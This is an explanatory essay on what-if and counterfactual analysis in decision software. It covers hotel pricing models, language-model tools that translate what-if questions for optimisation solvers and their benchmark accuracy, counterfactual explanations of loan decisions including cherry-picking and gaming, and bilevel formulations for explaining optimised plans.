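At the current price the hotel expects €14,426, so two of the three answers recommend a price rise that would lose money. If the manager trusts the line through past data, the hotel raises its price, holds back 55 rooms for about 20 guests, and takes roughly €10,400 a night instead of the €18,153 the model predicted. The solver correctly found the best plan given that line, which wrongly implies that higher prices attract more guests.

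The answer in the first row is probably the most common mistake, because a what-if tool leads people to change one number and leave the rest as they are. That is fine when the other numbers don't depend on the one being changed. Before running the system again, a reviewer should ask what else would change in the real hotel.

The hotel has never charged €220 on a quiet night or €180 on a busy one, so no statistical method would let it work out from these records how much of the difference in demand comes from the price. More data of the same kind would not help. The hotel could find out by charging different prices, ideally chosen at random, on similar nights. If its past prices had varied more, it could also compare nights that were alike in everything but price.

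Lenders face the same problem. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that fits a regression to past loans and uses it to estimate the return a loan would have earned at a different interest rate. If the lender charged riskier borrowers higher rates, the estimated effect of the rate may include defaults that the borrowers' circumstances caused. The paper lists matching and randomised trials as alternatives. It also proposes asking a language model for the counterfactual, on the grounds that its training gives it relevant knowledge and an ability to reason about causes. This might produce sensible guesses about how borrowers react, but they can't replace observations.

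Business software often answers what-if questions with models fitted to past records. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (Gathani, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) collects 405 such questions, including what share of a bank's customers would leave if complaints fell by half. Its system answers them with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The forest can estimate how often customers with fewer complaints left. But if high fees cause customers both to complain and to leave, making it harder to complain will reduce complaints without keeping any more customers.

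Another problem with the price of €250 is that the hotel has never charged it. Outside the range of past data, the prediction depends mostly on the type of model. The straight line predicts 280 full-price guests at €1,000 a night, in a hotel with 100 rooms. A decision tree would split the two past prices somewhere between them, say at €200, and predict 46 guests at every higher price, including €1,000. Neither method produces a warning that the price is outside the data. Software can check whether each input lies between the lowest and highest values in the data, but this misses unfamiliar combinations. For example, the hotel has charged €220 and has had quiet nights, but it has never charged €220 on a quiet night.

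Optimisation makes this worse, because a solver picks the option with the best predicted result, which is often one where the prediction is too optimistic. If the hotel's system set the price itself and based its predictions on the straight line, it would always choose the highest price allowed.

### Asking in plain language

Many reviewers cannot edit a model themselves. At Microsoft, the planners who oversee the supply of servers to its Azure data centres used to take their what-if questions to engineers. One question could occupy more than three operators and an on-call engineer. Li, Mellou and colleagues built OptiGuide to let planners ask these questions in ordinary English (*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization*, 2023).

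OptiGuide uses a language model as a translator and leaves the optimisation to a solver. One of the paper's examples is a coffee company that buys beans from three suppliers, roasts them in two places and ships them to three shops. A user asks what would happen if supplier 1 could not ship to roastery 2. The software goes through these steps:

1. It adds examples of earlier questions with their correct code, and a description of the available functions, to the user's question.
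2. The language model writes a line of code that sets shipments from supplier 1 to roastery 2 to zero.
3. A safeguard checks the code, and sends it back for another attempt if it fails.
4. The solver finds the cheapest plan under the new constraint.
5. The language model turns the solver's output into an answer in English, with a comparison of the old and new costs.

The company's data stays with the solver and the database, so the company never has to send it to the language model. The language model doesn't do the arithmetic, which removes one common source of errors.

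Li and colleagues tested this on five problems, including the coffee company, staff assignment and facility placement. They grouped the questions into sets, usually of 10 to 30 closely related ones, and counted a set as passed only if every answer in it was right. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model and now an old one, passed 59% of the sets without any examples. It passed 93% when given ten examples from the same set, and 84% with ten from other sets. The scoring is strict, but the questions within a set come from one template with different names filled in, so the 93% is mainly evidence that the model could handle new versions of a question it had just seen answered.

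Microsoft used the system for the Azure supply chain, where the optimisation problem has about 500 megabytes of input and the solver produces a new plan every hour. Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions*, report an accuracy of around 90% with GPT-4. They estimate that planners save about 23% of the time they spend investigating the plan, and say that answers arrive in minutes instead of days. Most of these researchers work at Microsoft, and they do not explain how they estimated the saving. At 90% accuracy, a planner who asks ten questions a day gets about one wrong answer daily. Microsoft limited the risk by supporting only the most common questions at first and showing planners which types the tool can handle.

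Narrowing the range of questions also allows a much smaller model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Small Language Models for Application Interactions*, trained several small models on about fifty types of task in the same Azure application, with a thousand examples of each. The best, Phi-3 mini, reached 95.9% accuracy for about 0.2 cents per question. GPT-4-turbo, which was given examples in the prompt instead, reached 88.2% at best, for 42 cents per question. The smaller models also learned to recognise questions outside their range, such as requests for help with an email or questions about the weather. These made up 3–5% of what people typed.

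Outside its home ground OptiGuide did much worse. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Information Meets Large Language Models*, took 30 industrial problems and had specialists write ten questions about each. Some questions required the software to delete or combine constraints, as when a warehouse closes. The paper's own system, Explainable Operations Research, also has one component that writes code and another that checks it. With GPT-4-Turbo as the language model, the share of correct results was:

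| Method | No example | One example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-Turbo alone | 63.0% | 88.0% |
| OptiGuide | 30.3% | 69.3% |
| Explainable Operations Research | 88.3% | 95.3% |

The comparison puts OptiGuide at some disadvantage, because its designers meant it to have several examples from the same application. Still, a what-if tool that works well in one company may need a lot of work before it suits another.

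Zhang and colleagues also try to measure how much a question changes the model. They represent the old and new versions as networks of variables and constraints and count the entries that differ. In their airline example, the user limits the number of aircraft of two types and the cost rises from $200,000 to $215,000. The generated answer rates the impact at about 8 out of 10 and cites a count of 100 changes as support. The $15,000 increase is the useful part of that answer. The count doesn't measure impact, because cutting a limit from 100 to 99 changes one entry, and so does cutting it to zero.

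Researchers have tested newer models on harder tasks. In *OR-Space*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 language models folders of business documents, data files and old code, and asked them to revise an optimisation model to fit new requirements. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 81% of its revisions giving the right objective value, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 80% and GPT-5.4 with 79%. Gemini's score rose to 94% when the researchers pasted all the files into one prompt, so much of the difficulty was in finding and connecting the right files. These tasks are harder than a typical what-if question because they often involve several linked changes, and developers have since released stronger models.

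The same tests included questions about why a solution looked as it did. Skill at revising a model was a poor predictor of skill at explaining a solution. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 66% of its revisions right but scored 14 out of 100 for its explanations. GPT-5.4 had the best explanation score, 87.

The most recent figures come from another field, power engineering. *A research world model of power engineering learns its dynamics* (2026) tested a specially trained model on 449 new what-if questions. The model directed 87.8% of them to exactly the right operation, compared with 76.8% for a general-purpose language model given the same list of operations.

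### A fluent answer to a different question

Suppose the hotel manager types, "What if full-price demand goes up by 8?" and the language model interprets the 8 as 8%. It sets the mean forecast to 43.2 instead of 48. The solver finds the best plan for 43.2, and the manager reads that the hotel should hold back 40 rooms for an expected revenue of €14,682. The correct figures are 45 rooms and €15,066. The wrong answer is grammatical and comes from a real solver, and both numbers have moved in the direction the manager expected.

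Li, Mellou and colleagues give a real example of an ambiguous question: "Can we dock demand xc132 fifteen days earlier?" The fifteen days could count back from today, the planned date or the deadline. They also saw OptiGuide write code that ran smoothly but was completely wrong, for instance because it matched the wrong piece of text. Their safeguard misses such mistakes because it only catches code that fails to run.

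Such errors are also common in the later tests. Across all 20 models in OR-Space, 19.1% of revisions ran without error but gave the wrong value, slightly more than the 18.2% that crashed. In a related task, the models had to build a plan for training fighter pilots from scratch. The data gave 10 jets in the first year and 15 in the second, with five pilots trained per jet, so the correct answer was 125 pilots. Gemini 3.1 Pro invented a separate group of combat jets, maximised their number and got 25. The solver labelled this result "optimal" because it was the best solution to the problem Gemini had set up.

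Gathani and colleagues tested whether language models could build a complete what-if screen, with sliders and charts, from one question. GPT-5 produced no working screen for 21% of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 17% and GPT-4o for 45%. Those failures are obvious, but between 36% and 82% of the working screens, depending on the model, also got some part of the question wrong, most often by changing or dropping the objective or a constraint.

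In one case the question was how much more advertising a company needed to push sales past $950,000, in weeks when one type of advertising was low. The screen that GPT-5 built showed that no increase would be enough, with a maximum of $933,027. But the code had searched only a narrow set of increases, and had fitted its predictions to all the weeks instead of the ones in the question. The researchers' own system, given the same analysis to carry out, found increases that reached the target, with predicted sales of $1,253,612. A manager looking at the first screen would have given up on a target that the data suggested was within reach. (The higher figure is still a prediction from past data. If the company used to advertise more in weeks when it already expected good sales, then buying more advertising may not have the predicted effect.)

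People misread these questions too. Two of the researchers independently wrote down what each of the 405 questions meant, and at first disagreed on 44% of them. A better language model will make fewer clear mistakes, but it can't determine which of two reasonable meanings the user meant.

The simplest check is to show the user the changed input before the result. A manager who read "Mean forecast: 40 → 43.2" would see the hotel's error at once. In a more general version built by Gathani and colleagues, a language model first writes a short specification of the data subset, outcome, change, constraints and objective, and ordinary software then builds the screen from it. About 52% of the specifications were correct at first, and repairs aimed at known kinds of error raised this to 80%. The other 20% would still produce wrong screens, but a user can find the mistake in a short list instead of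 in pages of code.

*ORPilot* (2026) proposes something similar for optimisation models. An added component would classify each request as a change to the data or to the structure, then edit a standard description of the model in a format that other software can check. For a request such as "what if no supplier may provide more than 40% of our purchases?", it would add one constraint and leave the rest unchanged. A reviewer could then compare the two versions to see exactly what changed.

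Software can also ask the user what a question means before answering it. Simchi-Levi and colleagues give the example "Can we utilize factory F better?", where "better" might mean more cheaply, more fully or more evenly. They suggest that the system should ask until only one meaning is left. People also partly discover what they want by seeing proposals. According to *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), a good assistant must judge when to propose a solution and when to challenge the user's assumptions, without making the conversation too long.

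*SAILOR* (2026) found that clarifying questions can correct wrong numbers but cannot repair a model whose structure the software got wrong. In its tests, a simulated user always replied with the exact value, which real users often can't do. On one set of linear problems, the system still reached the right objective value only 27% of the time when it had to ask for missing numbers, and 46% when it had everything from the start.

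*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) uses known results from the theory behind shadow prices to test code written by a language model. Relaxing a constraint can never make the best result worse, so if adding a room to the hotel lowers its expected revenue, the code must be wrong. Nobody needs to know the right answer to see this. In a linear problem, each extra unit of a resource must also be worth no more than the one before. These tests can prove that a model is faulty but not that it is correct. They would not catch the hotel's mistake over "by 8", because a forecast of 43.2 gives a consistent model.

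## The smallest change that would reverse a prediction-based decision

The search for a counterfactual explanation is easiest to follow when a system scores each case and compares the score with a threshold, as many lenders do.

Such a lender can approve or refuse a loan, and its objective determines how likely repayment must be for it to approve. Suppose it earns £1,000 if the borrower repays and loses £4,000 otherwise. Lending then raises expected profit when 1,000p > 4,000(1 − p), where p is the probability of repayment, so the lender should approve when p is above 0.8.

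### How the method works

Suppose the lender's score, with both amounts in thousands of pounds, is

score = income − 2 × debt.

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 25, which corresponds to a repayment chance of about 0.8. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000 scores 10, so it refuses the loan.

Write θ for the applicant's data, θ′ for the altered data, s(θ′) for the altered score and t for the target score, here 25. Wachter and colleagues search for the θ′ that minimises

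λ × (s(θ′) − t)² + d(θ, θ′).

The first part is a penalty for missing the target, which is zero when the altered case scores exactly 25 and grows with the square of the gap. The second part, d, keeps the change small by adding the distance between the original case and the altered one. λ sets how much a miss counts relative to distance. The software solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the score is close enough to the target.

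The distance has to put income and debt on a common scale. One way is to divide each change by the feature's typical spread among applicants and add up the results. If the spreads are £12,000 for income and £5,000 for debt, gaining a point by raising income £1,000 adds about 0.083 to the distance, while gaining it by cutting debt £500 adds 0.1. The smallest change therefore uses income alone. If income rises by r thousand pounds, the formula becomes λ(15 − r)² + r/12. This is smallest at r = 15 − 1/(24λ), or at r = 0 if that number is negative.

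| λ | Income in the answer | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | £30,000 | 10 |
| 0.01 | £40,833 | 20.83 |
| 0.1 | £44,583 | 24.58 |
| 1 | £44,958 | 24.96 |

The answer approaches £45,000 without reaching it, so the software has to aim slightly above the threshold or round up. The applicant then learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, as in Wachter and colleagues' example.

Other ways of measuring distance give other answers:

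| Distance | Income in the answer | Debt in the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of the changes in pounds | £30,000 | £2,500 |
| Sum of the changes, each divided by its spread | £45,000 | £10,000 |
| Straight-line distance, each change divided by its spread | £38,852 | £6,926 |

All three altered cases score 25. Minimising the total size of the changes tends to concentrate them in a few features, while minimising straight-line distance spreads them across all the features. As with the hotel, the model does not determine which distance is right.

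The method also works on models that people can't interpret. Wachter and colleagues used it on a small neural network with 941 weights. In such a model, the search can get stuck at a change that is better than similar changes but not the best overall, so they start it from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

### Requirements that came later

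The smallest change to a person's data may not make sense. Wachter and colleagues looked for the smallest changes that would have given law students an average predicted grade, using data that coded race as 0 or 1. One answer set race to 2.02. After they restricted race to 0 or 1, the answer for another student raised an earlier grade average from 3.3 to 4.4, above the top of the usual four-point scale. When they divided each change by the feature's standard deviation, the same student needed an entrance exam score of 33 instead of 30.5, with no change in grades.

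Researchers have since added requirements:

- The explanation should change few features, so that people can take it in.
- The altered case should be plausible, meaning that it resembles cases in the data. If almost nobody on £30,000 owes as little as £2,500, that answer fails.
- The change should be actionable, meaning that the person can make it. Software usually holds some features fixed and lets others move in only one direction, such as age. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) lets users name the features they are willing to change.
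- There should be several answers that differ from each other, because an applicant who cannot earn more may be able to pay off debt. The best-known method for this is DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations.

Apart from diversity, these requirements fit into one problem:

minimise d(θ, θ′) subject to s(θ′) ≥ t, θ′ in A, and q(θ′) ≥ ρ.

A is the set of cases the person could reach, q measures how common a case is, and ρ is the lowest acceptable value of q. Someone has to choose A, ρ and the distance.

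The requirements conflict. *PAR* (2026) reports that, across methods, more plausible answers generally lie further from the original case. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) notes that very few methods prioritise plausibility. Comparisons used to be unreliable because researchers used different data, models and measures. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) therefore ran the same tests on 14 methods, using 18 datasets. Most of the methods for single cases achieved perfect validity, meaning that their answers changed the prediction, so the choice between them depends mainly on the other requirements.

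*Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead changes the model, training it so that its counterfactuals are plausible and actionable. This lowered a measure of implausibility by around 10% on two credit datasets, but made no significant difference on a standard census dataset. The method can help a lender building a new system, but it cannot explain a refusal that an existing system has already issued.

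### What an applicant and a reviewer need

An applicant wants to know what to do next, so the search should hold fixed whatever the applicant cannot change. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) does this by giving such features an infinite cost. A reviewer who suspects discrimination instead needs to hold income and debt fixed and change the applicant's sex. If the software rules out changes of sex because they are useless as advice, it will never show that sex made the difference.

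In *Counterfactual Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions*, Sokol and Flach (2019) trained a model on German credit data and found that its decision on one woman's loan would have changed had she been a man. Their software lets a user ask for an explanation that includes or leaves out a chosen feature, so an applicant and a reviewer can request different explanations from the same model.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that the features useful for advice and those useful for contesting a decision barely overlap, so no single explanation can serve both purposes. They also argue that evidence of discrimination need not be the smallest change. In their example, Kenji would have got a job either with one more year of experience or if he had been white. The software counts the extra year as the smallest change, but they say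 Kenji can still object that he would have got the job if he had been white, because there is no neutral way to decide which change is smaller.

Testing one trait at a time can miss discrimination. A black woman who failed might also have failed as a white woman or as a black man, but succeeded as a white man. With n traits that each take two values, a reviewer has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of changes to test, which is 3 for two traits and 31 for five. Even if none of them changes the decision, the model may still discriminate through another feature, such as a postcode that reveals race. Wachter and colleagues think that large-scale statistics are probably better than individual explanations at uncovering systematic bias.

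The two readers may also need different comparisons. Fernández-Loría and colleagues replace features with preset values rather than searching for the nearest ones. They count a set of features as an explanation if replacing all of them changes the decision but replacing only some does not. For a manager, the preset value can be the average across all applicants. For an applicant, they suggest the value expected of similar people whom the system would approve.

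Fernández-Loría and colleagues tried both on loans from the lending platform Lending Club, with a simulated system making the decisions. One rejected applicant had asked for $12,372 more than average, but within $1 of the amount expected from similar successful applicants. The applicant's income was $32,926 lower than expected. The researchers conclude that the applicant should be given income, not the loan amount, as the reason for the rejection. The evidence about the amount is weaker than it looks, because the calculation of the expected amount used the monthly instalment. All the loans had the same interest rate and length, so the instalment practically determines the amount.

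### Explaining the decision or the score

Many tools explain a prediction by giving each feature a weight. SHAP, one of the most popular, adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the score. Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that these weights can mislead people who want to understand the decision.

One of their examples has three features, A, B and C, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. The system says yes when the score is at least 1, and the score is

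A + B + 10AC + 10BC.

With features A, B and C all present, the score is 22. SHAP ranks C as the most important, with a weight of 10, compared with 6 each for A and B. Removing C lowers the score to 2, and removing just A or just B lowers it to 11, but the decision is still yes in each case. The decision changes only when both A and B are removed, which lowers the score to 0. The single counterfactual explanation is therefore A and B together, which does not include C.

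Applying SHAP to the decision instead of the score gives A and B weights of 0.5 each and C a weight of 0. This is better, but the weights would be the same in a system where removing either A or B was enough, so an applicant could not tell from them whether to fix one problem or two. Weights on the score are still useful when the score matters, for instance if it sets the interest rate.

Written reasons can fail in the same way. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines the explanations language models give when a system of fixed rules has denied a request. If two rules each justify the denial and the explanation mentions only one, the explanation is true, but fixing the stated problem does not reverse the denial. The reader has no sign of the second reason. A reviewer can catch this by entering the suggested change and running the system again.

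### Many answers, and a provider who chooses

Fernández-Loría and colleagues list 15 counterfactual explanations for a single Lending Club refusal. The organisation that made the decision usually chooses which one to show, and may prefer one that hides a problem.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give an example of how easy this is. A 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job fails to get a loan. Two of the changes that would have got it for her are:

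| Change | Features changed | Distance after rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €3,000 more income, and male | 2 | 1.044 |
| €1,000 more income, a permanent job, and one year older | 3 | 1.025 |

A lender that has promised to give the explanation with the fewest changes should show the first row. If it would rather not mention sex, it can look at both explanations and then announce that it ranks them by distance. Both criteria are standard, so an outsider has little reason to object.

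Hinns and colleagues found that even an auditor with full access to the procedure can struggle to detect cherry-picked explanations. The usual quality measures often varied more among honest explanations than they changed because of cherry-picking. They recommend standard, reproducible procedures instead of detection afterwards. The lender above would commit to a distance measure, a rule for ties and a random seed before anyone asks for an explanation.

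The provider may also have commercial motives for choosing one explanation over another. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (Greene, Martens and colleagues, 2023) proposes selling advertising space next to explanations and examines what could go wrong. For example, if a job applicant learns that knowing the programming language Python would have led to an interview, a company that sells Python courses may want to advertise to them. The provider would then have a reason to choose the explanation that advertisers pay most for, or to add unnecessary features to it, which Greene and colleagues call a "spam explanation".

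Huang and Grote propose letting the person affected choose a limited number of questions, with help from a caseworker who knows what is worth asking. They limit the number because repeated answers can reveal personal data or the model itself. A reviewer inside the organisation doesn't need that limit but does need direct access to the system, because a reviewer who sees only one ready-made explanation is as dependent on the provider as the applicant is.

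### When the model changes

Counterfactual answers only just cross the decision threshold, so a small change in the system can invalidate them. In the Lending Club simulation, the system refused applicants whose estimated chance of default was above 23%. Either an average loan amount or an average income would have been enough for one refused applicant to succeed. The same applicant would have needed both if the limit had been 2.5 percentage points lower.

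Retraining has a similar effect. Suppose the lender in the first example updates its model and the weight on debt rises from 2 to 2.2. An applicant who followed the advice and now earns £45,000, still with £10,000 of debt, scores 23 and fails again. They would now need an income of £47,000. An applicant who instead cut their debt to £2,500 scores 24.5 and also fails, but would have to pay off only another £227. The second route was safer because it left less debt, so the higher weight lowered the score by less.

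One response is to require the altered case to pass under every model in a set of likely ones, which is robust optimisation applied to explanations. Here the advice would be £47,000 from the start, £2,000 more than the current model requires. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) and *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) both address cases where several models are equally good. A lender could also promise to honour its advice for a year, so that the applicant does not bear the risk of a model update. Updates are less of a problem for a reviewer looking into a past refusal, provided the lender has kept the old version of the model.

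### Manipulation and gaming

A dishonest provider can give false answers as well as cherry-pick true ones. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews research on "fairwashing", in which a firm builds a second model that makes nearly the same predictions as an unfair one but has fair-looking explanations. Researchers have proved that this can deceive even an auditor who sees the original model's predictions, if the auditor relies on explanations and does not inspect the model.

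One advantage of counterfactuals is that anyone who can run the real system can check them by entering the altered case and seeing whether the decision changes. This test exposes a false counterfactual but doesn't reveal true ones that the provider left out. It also works only if the system treats test cases like real ones. Hinns and colleagues describe earlier work in which models behaved unfairly on real data but looked fair under SHAP, because many of the artificial cases that SHAP creates do not resemble real ones.

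Applicants can misuse counterfactual explanations. In Sokol and Flach's German credit model, one applicant with modest savings was refused a loan, but would have got it with more than £100 in the savings account, with no savings account, or by not disclosing the account's status. Another was refused £836 but would have got a loan by asking for up to £663, or for between £883 and £1,285. After seeing these explanations, the first applicant might hide the account and the second might ask for a larger loan.

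Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, say good advice changes both the decision and what the lender cares about, which is whether the borrower will repay. Paying off debt may well do both, but hiding a savings account changes only the decision. Sokol and Flach found the oddities by reading the counterfactuals. Correcting the model is a better remedy than keeping the explanation secret, which would leave the fault in place.

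Some reasons for secrecy remain. In the two-feature example, the answers "income of £45,000" and "debt of £2,500" are two points on the straight line that separates refusal from approval, which is enough to reveal the lender's whole rule. Reconstructing a real model takes many more answers, but giving each applicant several diverse ones speeds this up. Huang and Grote add that privileged people are better placed to game a system, which could deepen inequality. These reasons support limiting what applicants see, but they do not justify withholding anything from a reviewer.

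### Whether the decision was right

Even an honest and stable counterfactual describes only the model, but people may take it as evidence of a mistake. If a nearly identical applicant would have got the loan, the refusal looks arbitrary. To examine how much this argument proves, Freiesleben and colleagues compare the model's decision with the one the lender would make if it used the same threshold but knew the true chance of repayment given the applicant's data.

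They prove that if the two similar cases deserve the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them, but that one may be the counterfactual case rather than the original applicant's. In their counterexample, each applicant has a single feature x between 0 and 1, the true chance of repayment is x, and the lender approves applicants whose estimated chance is above 0.5. A faulty model estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused. The nearest approval is just above 0.25, where the estimate passes 0.5. The true chances are only about 20% and 25%, so the lender should refuse both. Correcting the error that the counterfactual exposed would mean refusing the second applicant, and the first would still not get a loan.

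Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside ethical objections, including discrimination. Huang and Grote consider these objections, and ask only whether the evidence is strong enough to start a review, not to overturn the decision. By that standard, if changing only the applicant's race would reverse a loan refusal, the refusal warrants a review, whatever the applicant's true chance of repaying.

Freiesleben and colleagues use other evidence, such as incorrect data, to show that a particular decision is wrong by the lender's own standards. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose mortgage application fails because the bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would alert her to the error only if it happened to mention that ratio, while a copy of her record would show it directly. Running the system again with the correct ratio would then show whether the error changed the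 decision.

Equally good models can also disagree about a decision. If a lender could just as reasonably have chosen any of 100 models, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 approve, then at least 30 are wrong about that applicant, whichever decision is correct. A reviewer who sees this split has good reason not to rely on the one model the lender happened to pick.

The last kind is information the model never used. If a program accuses a student of cheating, the student may have dated drafts and handwritten notes that show otherwise. A counterfactual search won't find these, because it can only vary the features the model already has.

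## The smallest change that would alter an optimised plan

Software can check whether a higher income would have got an applicant a loan just by working out a score and comparing it with a threshold, but it has to solve the whole optimisation problem again to check whether a different price or forecast would have changed the plan. Finding the smallest change may require re-solving the problem a great many times. Ten parameters with five possible values each give nearly ten million combinations. Trying them all would take about eleven hours at 4 milliseconds each, the time Fellahi measured for a small linear model.

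A second difficulty is that a plan has to be better than every alternative, whereas the applicant in the lending example only has to reach a fixed score. A change that improves one plan often improves the alternatives too.

### Stating the question

Kurtz and colleagues start from the linear problem that the system has already solved:

minimise cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b and x ≥ 0.

In a food-basket problem, x lists the quantity of each product and c lists the prices, so cᵀx is the total cost. A lists the nutrients in each product, and b lists the amount of each nutrient the basket must contain. The parameters θ are c, A and b, and x* is the plan the system chose.

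The person asking must specify the set H of parameter values that the explanation may use, the set G of desired plans, and a measure δ(θ, θ′) of how far the changed parameters θ′ are from the present parameters θ. G is usually a broad set, such as all baskets with at least 100 grams of a certain supplier's beans.

As with loans, the right choice of H depends on who is asking. For a supplier, H should cover only their own prices and perhaps the nutrients in their products. For a reviewer, H should cover any number that seems doubtful.

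### Weak, strong and relative explanations

A linear problem can have several optimal plans, but the solver returns only one. Partly for this reason, Kurtz and colleagues define three types of counterfactual explanation. S(θ′) denotes the set of optimal plans under the changed parameters.

- In a weak explanation, at least one optimal plan is a desired one: S(θ′) ∩ G is not empty.
- In a strong explanation, every optimal plan is a desired one: S(θ′) ⊆ G.
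- In a relative explanation, some desired plan x meets all the constraints and costs at most α times as much as the present plan: A′x ≥ b′, x ≥ 0 and c′ᵀx ≤ α cᵀx*.

The person asking chooses α. With α = 1.05, for example, the desired plan may cost up to 5% more than the present one. The desired plan does not have to be optimal.

Kurtz and colleagues illustrate the types with two suppliers who both sell beans, rice and wheat. The cheapest basket is 1,750 grams of the first supplier's wheat, which costs 5,250. The second supplier, who would sell nothing, asks what price changes would put at least 100 grams of their beans and 250 grams of their rice in the cheapest basket.

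| Type | Change in the second supplier's prices | What the solver then buys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative, α = 1 | Wheat from 500 to 29.1 | 1,750 g of the second supplier's wheat |
| Weak | Beans from 1,434 to 150, rice from 1,336 to 75 | 1,750 g of the first supplier's wheat |
| Strong | None found in two hours | – |

Neither change gets the supplier's beans and rice into the basket the solver returns. After the relative change, a basket with the beans and rice would cost no more than 5,250, but a basket of the supplier's wheat alone costs about 509. After the weak change, a basket with the beans and rice costs the same as the old basket, which the solver happens to return.

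Any basket with the required 35 grams of fat also has enough energy and protein, so an optimal basket is one that supplies the fat at the lowest cost. The first supplier's wheat supplies fat at 150 per gram, and the weak prices, 150 for beans and 75 for rice, bring the cost of their fat to the same level. No change in prices can give a strong explanation, because a basket made up entirely of the cheapest source of fat is always optimal, and it can't contain both beans and rice.

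The basket that ties with the old one contains 6.8 kilograms of rice and nearly 25,000 kilocalories, while the daily requirement is 2,100. This small model has no upper limit on energy, which a reviewer who saw the basket would notice. When the supplier could also change the nutrients, the solver did find an explanation classed as strong, in which the beans are free and contain no calories.

### What would make 70 discounted rooms optimal

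Suppose the hotel's manager wants to sell at least 70 rooms at a discount. The system would then have to hold back 30 rooms instead of 37. By Littlewood's rule, it stops holding back the 31st room when the chance of at least 31 full-price guests falls to the discounted price divided by the full price. Changing one parameter at a time gives these answers:

| Parameter | Present value | Value needed for 70 discounted rooms |
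| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean full-price demand | 40 | about 33.5 |
| Discounted price | €120 | about €163 |
| Full price | €200 | about €147 |
| Standard deviation of demand | 10 | about 35.5 |
| Number of rooms | 100 | 107 |

At the exact threshold for the mean or for either price, holding back 30 rooms earns the same as holding back 31, so the explanation is weak. Going past the threshold, however slightly, makes it strong, so there is no smallest strong change. In practice, the hotel can round to the next cent.

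A forecast error would make the manager right about the 70 rooms only if the forecast were about 6.5 guests too high. How likely that is depends on where the figure of 40 came from. If it is an average over 100 similar nights, its standard error is about one guest, and an error of 6.5 is very unlikely unless something has changed, such as a new competitor opening nearby. If it is an average over four nights, the standard error is five guests, and an error of 6.5 would not be unusual.

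The second answer is mainly useful for putting a figure on goodwill. A cost per refusal works like a rise in the discounted price, so a manager who wants 70 discounted rooms for goodwill has to believe that each refusal costs the hotel about €43 in later bookings. The answer doesn't point to a possible mistake, because the hotel knows its own discounted price. It isn't much use as advice either, because €163 is only 18% below the full price, and the model's assumption that discount customers could fill the hotel would probably no longer hold.

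The answer about the standard deviation shows that the plan depends little on that number. A normal distribution with mean 40 and standard deviation 35.5 would give a 13% chance of fewer than zero guests, so it is not a credible forecast.

Relative explanations give very different figures. Since the hotel maximises revenue, the desired plan has to earn at least α times the present €14,426. With α = 1, a discounted price of €122.76 is enough for a plan with 70 discounted rooms. At that price, however, the system would still hold back 37 rooms, because the expected revenue from doing so would be about €14,600.

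The two types of explanation require opposite changes to the forecast. In the relative one, where the manager accepts 99% of the present revenue, mean demand has to rise to about 41.8, because more full-price guests increase the revenue of the desired plan. For that plan to be optimal, demand has to fall to 33.5. A reviewer who confused the two would look for the wrong error in the forecast.

### A problem inside a problem

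The hotel has a formula for its best plan, but most systems do not. The search for a weak explanation is then a two-level problem, which researchers call bilevel:

minimise δ(θ, θ′) over θ′ in H and x in G,

subject to x being an optimal solution of: minimise c′ᵀz subject to A′z ≥ b′ and z ≥ 0.

The outer problem is to find the smallest change to the parameters. The inner problem represents the system, which computes its best plan under the changed parameters.

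Ordinary solvers don't accept "x is optimal" as a constraint, but duality, the theory behind shadow prices, can turn it into inequalities. Suppose y puts a value of zero or more on each unit of each nutrient, and no product costs less than the nutrients in it are worth, so A′ᵀy ≤ c′. Every basket that meets the requirements then costs at least as much as the required nutrients are worth:

c′ᵀx ≥ (A′ᵀy)ᵀx = yᵀA′x ≥ yᵀb′.

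If a basket costs exactly yᵀb′, no basket can be cheaper. In the example with two suppliers, a value of 150 per gram of fat and zero for everything else makes the requirements worth 35 × 150 = 5,250. The wheat basket also costs 5,250, so it is optimal.

Kurtz and colleagues therefore replace the inner problem with

A′x ≥ b′, A′ᵀy ≤ c′, c′ᵀx ≤ b′ᵀy, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

This leaves one problem instead of two, but it is still hard because some of its terms multiply unknowns together. For example, c′ᵀx multiplies new prices by new quantities.

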